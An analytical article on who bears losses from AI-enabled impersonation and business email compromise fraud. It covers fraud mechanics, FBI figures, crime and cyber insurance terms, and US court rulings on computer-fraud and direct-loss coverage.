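# Who pays when an impersonator gets the money: insurance, bank and developer liability for AI-enabled payment fraud

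## How impersonation fraud moves money, and who may end up paying

Impersonation fraud is the theft of money by someone who poses as a person or business the victim trusts, such as a chief executive, a supplier, a lawyer or a bank. It is a kind of social engineering fraud, which works by deceiving a person into acting rather than by breaking into a system. When a fraudster uses a forged or hijacked business email to redirect a payment, investigators call it business email compromise. In recent years fraudsters have also used deepfakes, which are AI-generated voices, images or video made to pass as a real person.

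By the time anyone investigates, the thief is often abroad, unidentified or out of reach. The dispute over the loss is then between the company that paid, the banks that sent and received the money, an insurer, and perhaps even the company whose software produced the fake voice. American courts have been deciding such disputes since about 2010, but the cases have mostly involved ordinary emails. Judges in those cases interpreted terms like "computer fraud", "direct loss" and "authorized" without considering video calls that use a deepfake of a finance chief.

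### One fraud, step by step

An indictment that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed on 5 November 2026 lays out the sequence unusually well. The prosecutors accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of defrauding companies around the world of about $129 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. These are allegations. Authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the three men between June and September 2026, and extradition requests are pending.

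An impersonator first has to find out who in a company can send money, whose orders that person follows, and what sort of payment would seem normal. In an earlier email fraud that led to a guilty plea in Manhattan, the participants traded lists of people to contact and impersonate, scripts for requesting wires, email accounts, and bank accounts ready to receive the proceeds, according to the Department of Justice. The three men in the 2026 case allegedly targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments, according to court documents reported in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

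The false instruction came next, starting with an email to an employee, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. Prosecutors say the defendants followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The supposed executive referred the employee to a lawyer at a major law firm, whom the group also impersonated. Soall allegedly worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". It included language meant to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), an unsigned summary of the department's release. An employee with doubts could therefore check the request with both the chief executive and outside counsel and still be talking to the same group.

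Next, the fraudster directs the payment to a new account. In the chief-executive version, the fake lawyer supplies the account details. In the supplier version, the fraudster emails a customer to say that a real supplier has changed banks, and the customer sends the next payment it owes to the new account.

The payment itself is routine, but it is legally one of the most important steps. A real employee logs in with real credentials and orders a wire, so the bank receives a request that its customer is entitled to make. Lawyers call this an authorized payment, meaning that the account holder or someone acting for it ordered the payment, even if that person was deceived.

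The recipient then moves the money on. Prosecutors say the wires in the New York case went to accounts in nine countries, and that the conspirators then converted the funds into cryptocurrency. The holder of a receiving account may also be a victim. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a Missouri home buyer who wired over $1.3 million because of an email from a supposed title company. The receiving account's owner had fallen for a different scam and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

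Victims tend to discover the fraud when the real executive or supplier hears about the payment or asks why it never arrived. The next few hours matter a great deal. The FBI advises victims to contact their bank at once, request a recall of the funds, provide any indemnification documents the banks require, and file a complaint whatever the amount. Its recovery team then asks the receiving bank to freeze the account, and can pursue "second hop" transfers to further accounts. In 2025 the team did this in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take, or 58%. That rate covers only cases in which the team started the process, and frozen money has yet to be returned, so the typical victim should expect worse odds.

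A later payment to the account in the Missouri case bears on what a receiving bank can know. A month after that case, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank queried the wire with the sending bank because of the earlier freeze, and the sending bank recalled it.

### What AI has changed so far

AI has mostly changed the false instruction. Fraudsters, who could already forge a name on an email, can now also fake the phone call that an employee might once have used to check it. *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) quotes Jessica Barker of the security firm Cygenta as saying that a convincing voice clone needs 12 seconds of audio, or even five. Barker added that attackers use cloned voices more than faked video, which they tend to keep for specific, high-value targets. AI also speeds up the research, since software can scrape staff profiles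 and draft a personalized approach for each target. The later steps work much as they did before, and a wire reaches the bank in the same form whether it follows a deepfake call or a forged email.

The best-known loss fits Barker's description of video. In January 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million through a deepfake video call in Hong Kong. Keepnet, a security vendor, takes that figure from the Financial Times and Arup's confirmation. If prosecutors prove the New York indictment, it will be harder to treat Arup's loss as a freak event. Bot Mutiny lists six of the alleged losses, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The other four victims are two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a pet food maker. The six losses total about $31.9 million, which leaves roughly three quarters of the alleged total without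 a named sum and victim.

National figures give a less dramatic picture. The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses had some reported connection to AI. That headline number says little about clerks and wires, though, because $632 million of it came from investment scams. The breakdown for business email compromise is more to the point:

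| Business email compromise, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
| With a reported AI connection | 135 | $30.3 million | about $224,000 |

On these numbers, AI figured in about 1% of the losses. The true share is almost certainly higher, because victims can report AI only if they recognize it, and the FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI may be involved. As a rough check, the five American victims with losses listed in the indictment lost about $20 million in total, two thirds of the FBI's figure for the whole country in 2025, although some of those thefts may have happened in other years. The higher average loss in AI cases is based on 135 complaints, so a few large thefts could produce it.

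Still, if deepfakes had transformed this kind of fraud, total losses should have jumped whether or not victims noticed the AI. Reported losses from business email compromise have been high but fairly steady so far, at $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025.

Between March and May 2026, the research firm Gartner asked 297 senior security leaders what attacks their organizations had encountered in the past year. *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 79% had seen at least one email attack, 58% phishing by voice or text message, 41% a deepfake on an audio call and 36% one on a video call. Gartner counted attempts that staff caught as well as those that worked, so the percentages measure exposure rather than loss. Large companies now commonly encounter deepfakes, but more of them encounter email attacks, which is one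 reason the older email cases are still worth knowing in detail.

### Who might bear the loss

The payer bears the loss at first because the bank has taken the money out of the payer's account. The thief owes it back, but a claim against someone nobody can find is worth little. Everyone else can answer that they did not take the money. To make one of them pay, the payer needs either a contract in which that party agreed to bear the loss or a legal rule that assigns the loss to that party.

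| Party | What could move the loss there |
|---|---|
| Payer | Nothing need move it; the loss starts here |
| Payee, if the fraudster diverted a genuine debt | A rule or contract under which the misdirected payment still counts against the debt |
| Payer's bank | Its account agreement, a consumer protection rule, or Article 4A, the part of the US Uniform Commercial Code on wire and similar business transfers |
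| Receiving bank | A rule that makes it answer for crediting the wrong person, usually depending on what it knew |
| Insurer | The payer's policy |
| Platform that carried the email, call or message | A successful claim that it should have prevented the impersonation |
| AI developer (a company that makes, hosts or releases the model behind the fake) | A successful claim in negligence or product liability |

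More than one row can apply to the same loss. An insurer that pays a claim usually acquires the insured company's right to sue others, which lawyers call subrogation, so the loss can move from the company to its insurer and then, if a claim exists, to a bank or a developer. Before facing any legal obstacle to suing a developer, a victim has to find out which model cloned the voice. According to Bot Mutiny, the Justice Department has not identified the products used in the New York scheme.

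### How an insurance policy is put together

For most companies, the insurer is the first place to look for reimbursement, and whether it pays depends on how the parts of the policy fit together. An insuring agreement is the clause that promises to pay for a defined kind of loss. A policy usually has several, each with its own definitions, and a loss that fits none of them is uninsured. Exclusions remove cover for some losses that would otherwise be insured. The voluntary parting exclusion matters here because it denies cover when the insured willingly hands over property, even if deceived. An endorsement is an addition that widens, narrows or conditions the cover, and some insurers now sell endorsements that explicitly mention deepfakes.

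Money terms come last. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, a sublimit is a lower cap on one kind of loss, and the retention is the first part of the loss, which the insured bears itself. In the usual arrangement the retention comes off the loss before the cap applies:

*insurer's payment = the smaller of (loss − retention) and the applicable limit,*

with no payment at all if the loss is below the retention.

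Two kinds of policy might cover impersonation losses, though more often they don't. One is a crime policy, which insures a company against its own loss of money or property through listed crimes. Two of its usual insuring agreements sound as if they should apply. Computer fraud cover pays for loss directly caused by fraudulent use of, or entry into, a computer system, as the policy defines it. Funds transfer fraud cover pays for loss from instructions that someone posing as the insured sends to its bank without the insured's knowledge or consent. This second cover is a poor fit when an impersonator fools a clerk into wiring money, because the clerk knows about the transfer.

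A cyber policy insures against losses from computer incidents such as ransomware. DeField, Weeks and Moore (2026) explain in *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* that many standard cyber policies exclude social engineering losses because cyber insurers expect the crime insurer to cover them. The crime policy may also exclude these losses unless the company has bought an endorsement that covers them, so a business can have both policies and still be uninsured for this kind of fraud.

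Where cover exists, it is often small. DeField and colleagues put the common sublimit at $250,000 or less in both crime and cyber policies, with retentions usually much lower on crime policies. In their example, a company whose cyber policy has a $100,000 sublimit for fraudulent transfers and a $1 million retention would collect nothing on a $900,000 loss. Each of the six losses listed in the New York indictment was more than ten times $250,000. Companies that routinely send large wires can buy excess crime cover, which pays losses above the sublimit and brings total cover into the millions.

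Even the small cover may not pay out if the company fails to meet the policy's conditions. Some insurers require employees to confirm any change of bank details through a separate call or email, and may deny the claim if they don't. A stricter version, call-back verification, requires them to phone a number already on file. The insurer may also deny the claim for misrepresentation if the company said in its application that staff always verify new accounts and they do not.

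### A $900,000 wire

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster on a video call uses a deepfake of the finance chief's face and voice to ask a company's accounts clerk for an urgent payment to a new account. The clerk orders a $900,000 wire through the company's ordinary online banking, the bank carries out the order, and nobody recovers any of the money.

The company's policy has a computer fraud limit of $2,000,000 with a $50,000 retention. It also has a social engineering sublimit of $100,000 with a $25,000 retention. If the retention comes off the loss first, the possible results are these:

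| How the policy treats the loss | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | $850,000 | $50,000 |
| Social engineering fraud | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Neither, or an exclusion or unmet condition defeats the claim | $0 | $900,000 |

Some policies subtract the retention from the sublimit instead, which would cut the middle payment to $75,000. That difference is small compared with the $750,000 gap between the first and second rows. Courts have split over whether a deceived employee's payment belongs in the first row.

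## Whether a spoofed instruction is "computer fraud" and the loss "direct"

To recover up to its policy's computer fraud limit, a company must show that the impostor's trick met the policy's definition of "computer fraud" and caused the loss "directly". Federal appeals courts have disagreed about both requirements.

Those courts, called circuits, mostly cover separate regions of the country. In insurance disputes they apply state law, and if a state's highest court has not settled a point, they predict how it would rule. One circuit's decision does not bind another circuit. An unpublished decision generally does not bind later judges even in the same circuit, and several of the best-known rulings on payment fraud are unpublished.

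### Does computer fraud require a break-in?

Most of the policies in these cases define computer fraud in one of two ways. In some, it is the "use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer" of money. Others are narrower and require that someone fraudulently enter or change data in the insured's computer system. Insurers have argued that both definitions cover only hacking or something close to it.

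Medidata, which provides online services for clinical trials, had an insurance policy with data-entry wording. In September 2014 an accounts payable employee received an email showing the company president's name, address and photograph. It described a confidential acquisition and told her to follow the instructions of a lawyer named Michael Meyer. A man calling himself Meyer phoned the same day and demanded a wire transfer. She told him she would need an email from the president and the approval of two senior colleagues, so the impostor, posing as the president, emailed her and both colleagues. They sent $4,770,226. Two days later the impostor asked for more, and one of the approvers noticed an odd reply-to address.

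The trial court decision in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.* (S.D.N.Y. 2017) explains how the emails worked. An email has two sender addresses, like the return addresses on an envelope and on the letter inside it. The thief's code left the thief's real address on the envelope and put the address of Medidata's president on the letter. Medidata used Gmail, which matched the letter's address to the president's entry in a contact list and displayed the president's name and picture. The employees did not see the thief's real address.

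The insurer, Federal Insurance Company, replied that there had been no break-in. Medidata's inbox was open to mail from the public, and Gmail had added the picture as it normally did. Federal relied on Universal American, a 2015 decision by New York's highest court, in which health care providers had billed a health insurer for services they never performed. The court held that similar wording about data entry did not cover false content submitted by authorized users.

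In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit accepted that no hacking had occurred but still ruled for Medidata. It held that the spoofing code was itself a fraudulent entry of data, and that the code changed data by altering how the email system displayed the sender. In *Universal American*, the false information was in the claims, whereas Medidata's email system showed the wrong sender.

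That distinction is real but small. A fraudster who registers a lookalike address needs no code, and the email system displays that address accurately. In American Tooling, a case from the same month, the fraudster wrote from a domain containing "rnould", which is easy to misread as "mould". Traub Lieberman's *Imposter's Emails Constitute Covered Computer Fraud Says Sixth Circuit* (2018), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the victim might have lost under narrower wording. If so, a company's cover could depend on whether the thief used code or a lookalike spelling, and a finance director is unlikely to think to ask about that when buying a policy.

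Wording that covers the use of any computer looks far more generous, since almost every payment fraud now involves one. Judges who have ruled for insurers have worried about that breadth.

Pestmaster Services hired a contractor to handle its payroll taxes and allowed her to draw money from its account for invoices it had approved. She spent the money on her own expenses, leaving Pestmaster in debt to the Internal Revenue Service. In an unpublished 2016 decision, the Ninth Circuit held that "fraudulently cause a transfer" in Pestmaster's crime policy meant causing an unauthorized transfer. The court reasoned that a broader reading would turn the policy into a "General Fraud" policy, because almost every business transaction uses a computer.

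The result is easy to defend because nobody impersonated anyone, Pestmaster had agreed to the transfers, and the theft came after them. But the judges stated a much broader rule than those facts required. Read literally, it would defeat almost every claim involving a deceived clerk, because a wire that a clerk orders is an authorized payment.

A few months later, the Fifth Circuit extended this reasoning to an impersonation in *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016). A caller claiming to represent Petrofac, a supplier, asked an employee of the oil producer Apache to change Petrofac's bank details. The employee said the request had to be on letterhead. A week later, a letter arrived attached to an email from petrofacltd.com, though Petrofac's real domain was petrofac.com. An Apache employee phoned the number on the letterhead, which belonged to the criminals, and took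 the answer as confirmation, and another employee approved the change. Apache sent about $7 million to the new account and recovered much of it, leaving a claimed loss of about $2.4 million before a $1 million deductible.

The judges called the email "merely incidental" to an authorized transfer. The scheme had begun with a phone call, and Apache itself had asked for the letter. The judges added that by 2012, when the insurer issued the policy, the line between "computer" and "telephone" had blurred. Almost all frauds would involve some computer-assisted communication, so covering every scheme that included an email would turn computer fraud cover into general fraud cover.

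The judges' concern is reasonable, but the clause they were interpreting did not contain the word "incidental". They also relied on a survey of earlier cases, because Texas law favors reading identical insurance clauses the same way across states. They found only one other decision that had extended this wording to fraud by email, and the Connecticut court that made it had since vacated it, though the same survey would have a different result today.

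In the Sixth Circuit case *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety* (2018), a Michigan manufacturer had wired $834,107.76 in response to emails from someone posing as its Chinese supplier. Its insurer, Travelers, argued that the computer had to "fraudulently cause" the transfer, and that using one at some point in a fraudulent transaction was not enough. The court disagreed because the policy's definition of computer fraud did not require the fraud to make any computer do anything. The impostor had used a computer to send the emails that led the company to pay. The court added that Travelers could have limited the definition to hacking, as some other insurers had.

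In *Interactive Communications International, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Company* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit considered a fraud committed by telephone. Interactive Communications, known as InComm, sold prepaid codes that customers could load onto debit cards by calling an automated line. Fraudsters discovered that two simultaneous calls could redeem the same code twice. The trial judge reasoned that a telephone is not a computer. The appeals judges held that the callers had still used computers, because their phones operated the eight computers behind the line. InComm lost anyway because the judges held that its loss was not direct.

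### Whose loss, and when?

These policies often use "direct" in two senses. It can describe the loss, which raises the question of whose money disappeared and when. It can also describe the link between the fraud and the loss, and then the question is what may come between them.

Travelers used the first sense against American Tooling. It argued that the manufacturer lost nothing by paying the impostor, because it already owed the money to its real supplier, and that the loss came later, when it agreed to pay the supplier at least half of the debt again. The judges answered with an example in which Alex owes Blair five dollars and is about to hand over a bill when Casey runs past and snatches it. By Travelers' logic, Casey caused Alex no direct loss because Alex owed the money to Blair, a conclusion the judges thought defied common sense.

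The example depends on the bill being Alex's. RealPage, a property-management software company, handled rent payments for landlords through the payment company Stripe. Fraudsters obtained an employee's login details and redirected money due to the landlords. RealPage reimbursed its clients and claimed on its crime policy, which covered property that it owned or held for others. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit ruled for the insurer because Stripe, not RealPage, had held the money, as if Casey had snatched the bill from a courier rather than from Alex. RealPage could direct where the funds went, but the judges did not count that as holding them.

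An accounting firm faced a similar obstacle in Taylor & Lieberman, a 2017 Ninth Circuit case that the Southern District of New York discussed in Medidata. A thief took over a client's email account and persuaded the firm to wire out the client's money. The trial judge in Taylor & Lieberman stressed that the thief had stolen from the client, not the firm. A business that moves other people's money may therefore lose its claim before a court considers whether the theft was computer fraud.

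### Immediate or proximate cause?

An immediate cause produces a loss with nothing in between. A proximate cause is close enough to the loss for the law to count it, even if other events come between them. Under Georgia law, for example, a later event breaks the connection only if it is independent of the original wrong and the wrongdoer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

The InComm judges chose "immediate". On their reading, a loss is direct only if it comes at once, with nothing interrupting the path from the fraud. They then divided the fraud into four steps:

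1. A fraudster redeems a code a second time, and a debit card gains spending power.
2. InComm sends matching funds to the bank that issued the card, usually within 24 hours.
3. Someone uses the card to buy something.
4. The bank pays the merchant from InComm's money.

InComm argued that it lost the disputed $10.7 million at the second step. The judges decided that the loss occurred at the fourth, because InComm could still intervene until then. It had once done so by blocking cards associated with $1.9 million of duplicate redemptions, and that money was still in the account. Days or even years could pass between the first step and the last.

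In American Tooling, employees also took several steps between the fraud and the loss. After each false email, staff confirmed that the supplier had reached the next production milestone. The treasurer chose which bills to pay and typed the new bank details into the banking website, and a colleague approved the wire. The company had no process for verifying changed bank details. According to Traub Lieberman, the trial judge held that "direct" meant "immediate" and that these intervening events defeated the claim.

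The Sixth Circuit reversed without choosing between the two meanings, because it thought the company's loss satisfied both. It treated everything the staff did as a single step prompted by the email. On this view, the wire was the "point of no return", and even the InComm judges would have called the loss direct.

Travelers (2018) asked the full court to reconsider, complaining that the decision left insurers unsure whether a tort-style proximate cause test applied to crime policies. The court refused. The complaint has some force, since tort law decides how far a wrongdoer must answer for harm, while an insurer has agreed to pay only for particular risks. But the tests for proximate cause and "direct" loss may differ less than either side suggests. The Eleventh Circuit noted in InComm that a standard legal dictionary defines proximate cause partly as a cause that "directly produces an event".

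The Eleventh Circuit took up the question again, with different judges, in *Principle Solutions Group, LLC v. Ironshore Indemnity, Inc.* (2019). At 9:10 one morning, the controller of an IT staffing company received an email that seemed to come from a managing director. The sender told her about a secret acquisition and asked her to deal only with a lawyer named Mark Leach, who then sent wire details for a bank in China. The company's bank, Wells Fargo, held the payment and asked her to verify with Leach how he had received the instructions. Leach said the director had given them to him orally. She told Wells Fargo this, and by 11:21 the bank had wired more than $1.7 million.

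The policy covered loss "resulting directly from a fraudulent instruction". The majority read this phrase as a whole and held that it required proximate cause. The bank's intervention did not break the causal chain because the scammers had anticipated it and had told the controller to deal only with Leach, so that any check would lead back to them.

Judge Tjoflat, dissenting, accepted the proximate cause test but thought a jury should apply it. He counted eleven steps between the first email and the loss. Wells Fargo had sent the controller a warning that described this kind of fraud and advised customers to verify the person making the request. Tjoflat argued that if she could ignore the warning and the loss was still direct as a matter of law, the word "directly" meant nothing.

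The number of steps is a poor test because the same sort of transaction can be counted as two steps or eleven. A more useful test is when the company lost control of the money, and whether anything independent of the fraud had happened by then. InComm differs from a case like American Tooling on this test because InComm could stop the money leaving without anyone's permission, while a company that has sent a wire can usually only ask a bank to return or freeze it.

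Judges also disagree about what it means for coverage when an employee tries to verify a request but reaches the fraudsters, as happened in both Apache and Principle Solutions. The Fifth Circuit counted this against Apache, saying the transfer went to the wrong account only because Apache had failed to investigate properly. It also reasoned that Apache paid because it had genuine invoices to settle, not because of the email. Apache's trial judge had found that the email was still a "substantial factor" despite the confirmation call and the supervisor's approval.

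The Principle Solutions majority better explains how these frauds work. Someone who provides a fake lawyer, or a phone number on fake letterhead, expects the victim to verify the instruction and has arranged for the verification to succeed. But Tjoflat had a point that the majority's reasoning has no clear limit. If every failure to verify is foreseeable, it is hard to think of a warning that would break the chain of causation.

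In Medidata, Federal too argued that phone calls and internal approvals separated the emails from the loss. The trial judge distinguished Apache partly because Medidata's employees "did not invite" the spoofed emails. That was true of the first email, but the group email that led to the approvals arrived after the employee had told the caller she needed one. The judge also found Apache's reasoning unpersuasive to the extent it applied, which was a stronger ground for his decision. The Second Circuit affirmed, applying New York's proximate cause test and noting that the staff believed they were following a senior colleague's orders.

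The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Ernst & Haas Mgmt. Co. v. Hiscox* (2022). An employee of Ernst & Haas, a property management company, wired $200,000 on emailed instructions from someone posing as her superior. The insurer, Hiscox, argued that the employee was an intervening actor between the fraud and the loss. The court rejected that argument, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit’s Fraudulent Payments Coverage Ruling Has Implications for Cyber Insurance Purchasers* (2022). Because it was reviewing a dismissal, the court took the facts as the company alleged them and sent the case back to the trial court.

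### Different words or different judges?

| Case | Court | Amount | Key policy words | Winner | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pestmaster (2016) | 9th Cir., unpublished | Unpaid payroll taxes | "use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer" | Insurer | The company had authorized the transfers |
| Apache (2016) | 5th Cir., unpublished | About $2.4 million | Loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer" to cause a transfer | Insurer | The email was incidental to an authorized payment |
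| InComm (2018) | 11th Cir., unpublished | $10.7 million | Same as Apache | Insurer | The loss came several steps after the computer fraud |
| Medidata (2018) | 2d Cir., summary order | $4.8 million | Fraudulent "entry of Data into" a computer system, or change to data | Insured | Code made the email system misidentify the sender |
| American Tooling (2018) | 6th Cir., published | $834,000 | "direct loss" that computer fraud "directly caused"; fraud defined as in Pestmaster | Insured | Emails caused the transfer, and the money was gone once sent |
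| Principle Solutions (2019) | 11th Cir., published | $1.7 million | Loss "resulting directly from a fraudulent instruction" | Insured | The intervening events were foreseeable |
| RealPage (2021) | 5th Cir., published | Several million dollars | Property the insured owned or held for others | Insurer | Stripe held the money |
| Ernst & Haas (2022) | 9th Cir., published | $200,000 | Same as Apache | Insured, on the facts alleged | The deceived employee did not break the chain |

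Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in facts or policy wording. Pestmaster involved a dishonest contractor, and RealPage never held the money. Principle Solutions did not have to prove computer fraud, since its policy covered fraudulent instructions sent to the company. Medidata won under narrower wording than American Tooling's, but the trick used against it was more technical.

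Apache is harder to reconcile with American Tooling and Ernst & Haas. In all three, an employee paid an impostor because of an email, and the key wording was almost the same. The Fifth Circuit treated the employee's decision to pay as the real cause, while the other two courts treated it as the result the fraudster wanted. Two Eleventh Circuit panels also clearly disagreed about the phrase "resulting directly from" under Georgia law. In InComm, the first panel held that "directly" meant "immediately". Nineteen months later, in Principle Solutions, the second held that it meant "proximately", though InComm might have lost under either definition.

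The published decisions in American Tooling, Principle Solutions and Ernst & Haas favored the deceived company, while the unpublished decisions in Pestmaster, Apache and InComm favored insurers. RealPage, the exception among the published decisions, favored the insurer because of who held the money. *Crime Insurance for Social Engineering Thefts*, a commentary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes Ernst & Haas as repudiating an earlier unpublished ruling by the same court. Outside Texas, at least, a company with any-computer wording now has the stronger argument. But this rests on a handful of cases, and a state's highest court could change the answer for policies under its law.

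Insurers can also limit coverage through the wording of the policy. Many now place payments that the policyholder was tricked into making under separate, smaller sublimits, and others rely on exclusions. American Tooling's policy excluded losses from authorized staff entering "electronic data", but its definition of that term left out instructions to a computer. The judges decided that the bank details the treasurer had typed were instructions, so the exclusion did not apply.

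A clearer exclusion defeated the claim in the Ninth Circuit's *Cachet Financial Services v. Berkley Insurance Company*. Cachet had earlier persuaded the court that it had a viable claim under one part of its policy. It lost in July 2026, in another unpublished decision, because the policy excluded loss from an employee or a bank acting on any payment instruction that "proves to be fraudulent". Cachet objected that this made its cover illusory. The judges answered that narrow cover was no reason to ignore clear words, and that Cachet could have considered how useful the cover was before buying it.

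### A cloned voice on an ordinary phone line

None of the eight losses involved a deepfake, so it is partly guesswork how these rulings would apply if, for example, a fraudster phoned a clerk in the finance chief's cloned voice and sent no email.

Under any-computer wording, the company would need the court to adopt the American Tooling reading, in which a fraudster's use of his own computer is enough. It could argue that a computer made the deception possible by producing the voice. An insurer in a court that followed Apache would answer that this was a telephone fraud and the software was incidental. InComm would not help the company much, because the callers in that case were operating the victim's computers, whereas here the caller spoke only to a clerk.

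Even on the favorable reading, the company might struggle to prove its case. The insured usually has to prove that a loss falls within the cover, and a skilled human mimic could make an identical call without any relevant use of a computer. If the company has no recording of the call, its claim could fail for lack of evidence that the voice was synthetic.

Data-entry wording fits a phone call less well. On a traditional line, the fraudster enters no data into the company's computer system, so even the Medidata reading would probably not cover the loss. An internet-based office phone would strengthen the company's claim, since Medidata's policy counted connected communication facilities as part of the system. If the fraudster also falsified the caller ID to display the finance chief's name, the call would resemble the spoofed emails quite closely.

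The policy wording in Principle Solutions would avoid most of this. It defined a fraudulent instruction to include one that the company received by "telephone" and that purported to come from an employee, so the company would not have to prove that anyone used AI. But a call in a supplier's cloned voice would not meet that part of the definition, because a supplier is not an employee.

Causation should be easier than the computer question. If the clerk hangs up and orders the wire, little separates the deception from the loss. The company would satisfy a proximate cause test, and also an immediate cause test if the court, like the Sixth Circuit, treated the clerk's actions as part of the fraud.

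### A faked video call

A video call runs through computers at both ends, so any-computer wording fits it better. The company should succeed under the American Tooling reading. Even Apache would help the insurer less here. The email in that case followed a phone call and supplied new bank details for real invoices, while a fake finance chief on a video call may be the entire deception, with no real debt to pay, so it would be odd to call the computer use incidental. The insurer would have a stronger argument under Pestmaster's requirement that the transfer be unauthorized, if the court accepted it.

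Under data-entry wording like that in Medidata's policy, a video stream would probably qualify, because the policy defined data as any "representation of information" and included systems that the company merely used. It is less clear whether the stream's entry would be fraudulent in the required sense. If the company let a guest into the meeting and the software accurately displayed the guest's false picture, the insurer could compare the face to the false claims in Universal American. If the fraudster made the software attach the finance chief's name and profile photo to the stream, the company could rely on the Medidata decision, so the displayed name might matter more to the claim than the face.

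### The $900,000 wire again

The clerk in the running case saw the finance chief on a video call and ordered a $900,000 wire. If the policy has any-computer wording and a court follows American Tooling, the insurer pays $850,000 under the computer fraud limit, provided that no other clause limits tricked payments to the sublimit. The company does not need the proximate cause reading to recover. It lost control of the money once the bank sent the wire, so the loss is direct even under the Sixth Circuit's version of "immediate". The company would lose under the stricter view of the trial judge in American Tooling, who treated the employees' own actions as interruptions.

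If the court follows Apache, the insurer can argue that the clerk's authorized payment caused the loss and that a call to the finance chief's usual number would have prevented it. The company would then probably have to rely on the $100,000 social engineering sublimit. The choice between the Fifth and Sixth Circuits' readings changes the coverage for this wire by $750,000. Under data-entry wording, the same sum could depend on how the fraudster made the finance chief's name appear on the screen.

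If the bank had also held the payment, and the clerk had confirmed it by calling a number the fake finance chief supplied, the Principle Solutions majority would probably still have found the loss direct. The dissenter would have sent that question to a jury. If the policy contained Cachet's exclusion, the company could establish both "computer fraud" and a "direct" loss and still not collect the $850,000.

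## Whether a deceived payment is voluntary

A company that cannot prove computer fraud may turn to its policy's funds transfer fraud cover. Insurers answer that this cover applies only to transfers made without the company's "knowledge or consent", and that a company whose own clerk ordered the wire knew of the transfer and consented to it. They make a similar argument under the voluntary parting exclusion.

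### Deceived consent

Insurers begin their argument with what the employee meant to do. The clerk in the running case intended to send $900,000 to the new account, and did not mistype a number or press the wrong button.

The next premise is that people can act intentionally even when they have been deceived. A collector who buys a forged painting has still chosen to buy it. Similarly, the clerk was wrong about who wanted the money and why, but knew that money was leaving.

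The argument also requires treating the clerk's knowledge and consent as the company's, since a company can know or agree to something only through the people who act for it. Insurers conclude that if the clerk had authority to order wires, the company knew of this one and consented to it.

Policyholders reply that consent obtained by fraud is not consent. The Southern District of New York accepted this argument in Medidata and held that funds transfer fraud cover applied as well as computer fraud cover. The judge said the wire depended on the consent of several senior employees, "which was only obtained by trick", and that "larceny by trick is still larceny". He distinguished an earlier case in which a company had given Bernard Madoff money to invest. Although Madoff was dishonest, the company had in fact appointed him as its broker, whereas the man emailing Medidata was only pretending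 to be its president.

Both sides slightly overstate their case. A clerk who sends money at gunpoint intends the payment and knows exactly what is happening, so intent alone cannot make a payment voluntary. Insurers need a narrower definition, under which a payment is voluntary if nobody forced it, even if it was made in error.

The policyholders' reply also has a gap. Deceit may invalidate the company's consent, but it does not obviously negate its knowledge, and "without knowledge or consent" ordinarily means that both must be absent. The remark about larceny shows that the thief stole the money, but an insurer does not need to deny that. So the result often depends on whether the policy requires the company to have been unaware of the transfer itself or only of the fraud behind it.

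### Funds transfer fraud cover

Several courts have answered "the transfer", which is worse for policyholders. The Ninth Circuit did so in 2017 in *Taylor & Lieberman*. An employee of that accounting firm sent $94,280 to Malaysia and $98,485 to Singapore on instructions from a client's hijacked email account, according to Blaney McMurtry's *Ninth Circuit Finds No Coverage Under Crime Policy for Client Funds Lost* (2017), a commentary by lawyers in this field. She emailed a confirmation to the hijacked account each time. When a third request came from a different address, she phoned the client and discovered the fraud.

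The Ninth Circuit decided the case on the policy's definition of the cover, without revisiting the trial judge's ruling on direct loss. The firm had not known that the emails were fraudulent, but "it did know about the wire transfers", so the transfers fell outside the cover. The thief's emails to the firm fell outside it too, because the cover applied to instructions sent to a financial institution, and an accounting firm is not one.

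An Alberta judge followed Taylor & Lieberman a few months later. The Brick, a furniture and electronics retailer, had received an email saying its supplier Toshiba had changed banks, followed by a phone call to confirm the new details. It paid ten invoices to the new account and lost $224,475 after recoveries. According to Field Law's *The Brick Warehouse LP v Chubb Insurance Company Of Canada* (2017), the judge used a dictionary definition of consent, "permission for something to happen", and noted that the policy did not mention "informed consent". The judge concluded that the Brick had consented because its employee had permitted the bank to pay.

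The judge's second reason was that the employee, not a third party, had instructed the bank. Nobody had threatened the employee, who was "simply a pawn in the fraudster's scheme". "Pawn" is an odd word for someone whose consent decides the case, since a pawn does not choose its own moves. The second reason is still the stronger one, because it depends on who instructed the bank and not on a theory of consent.

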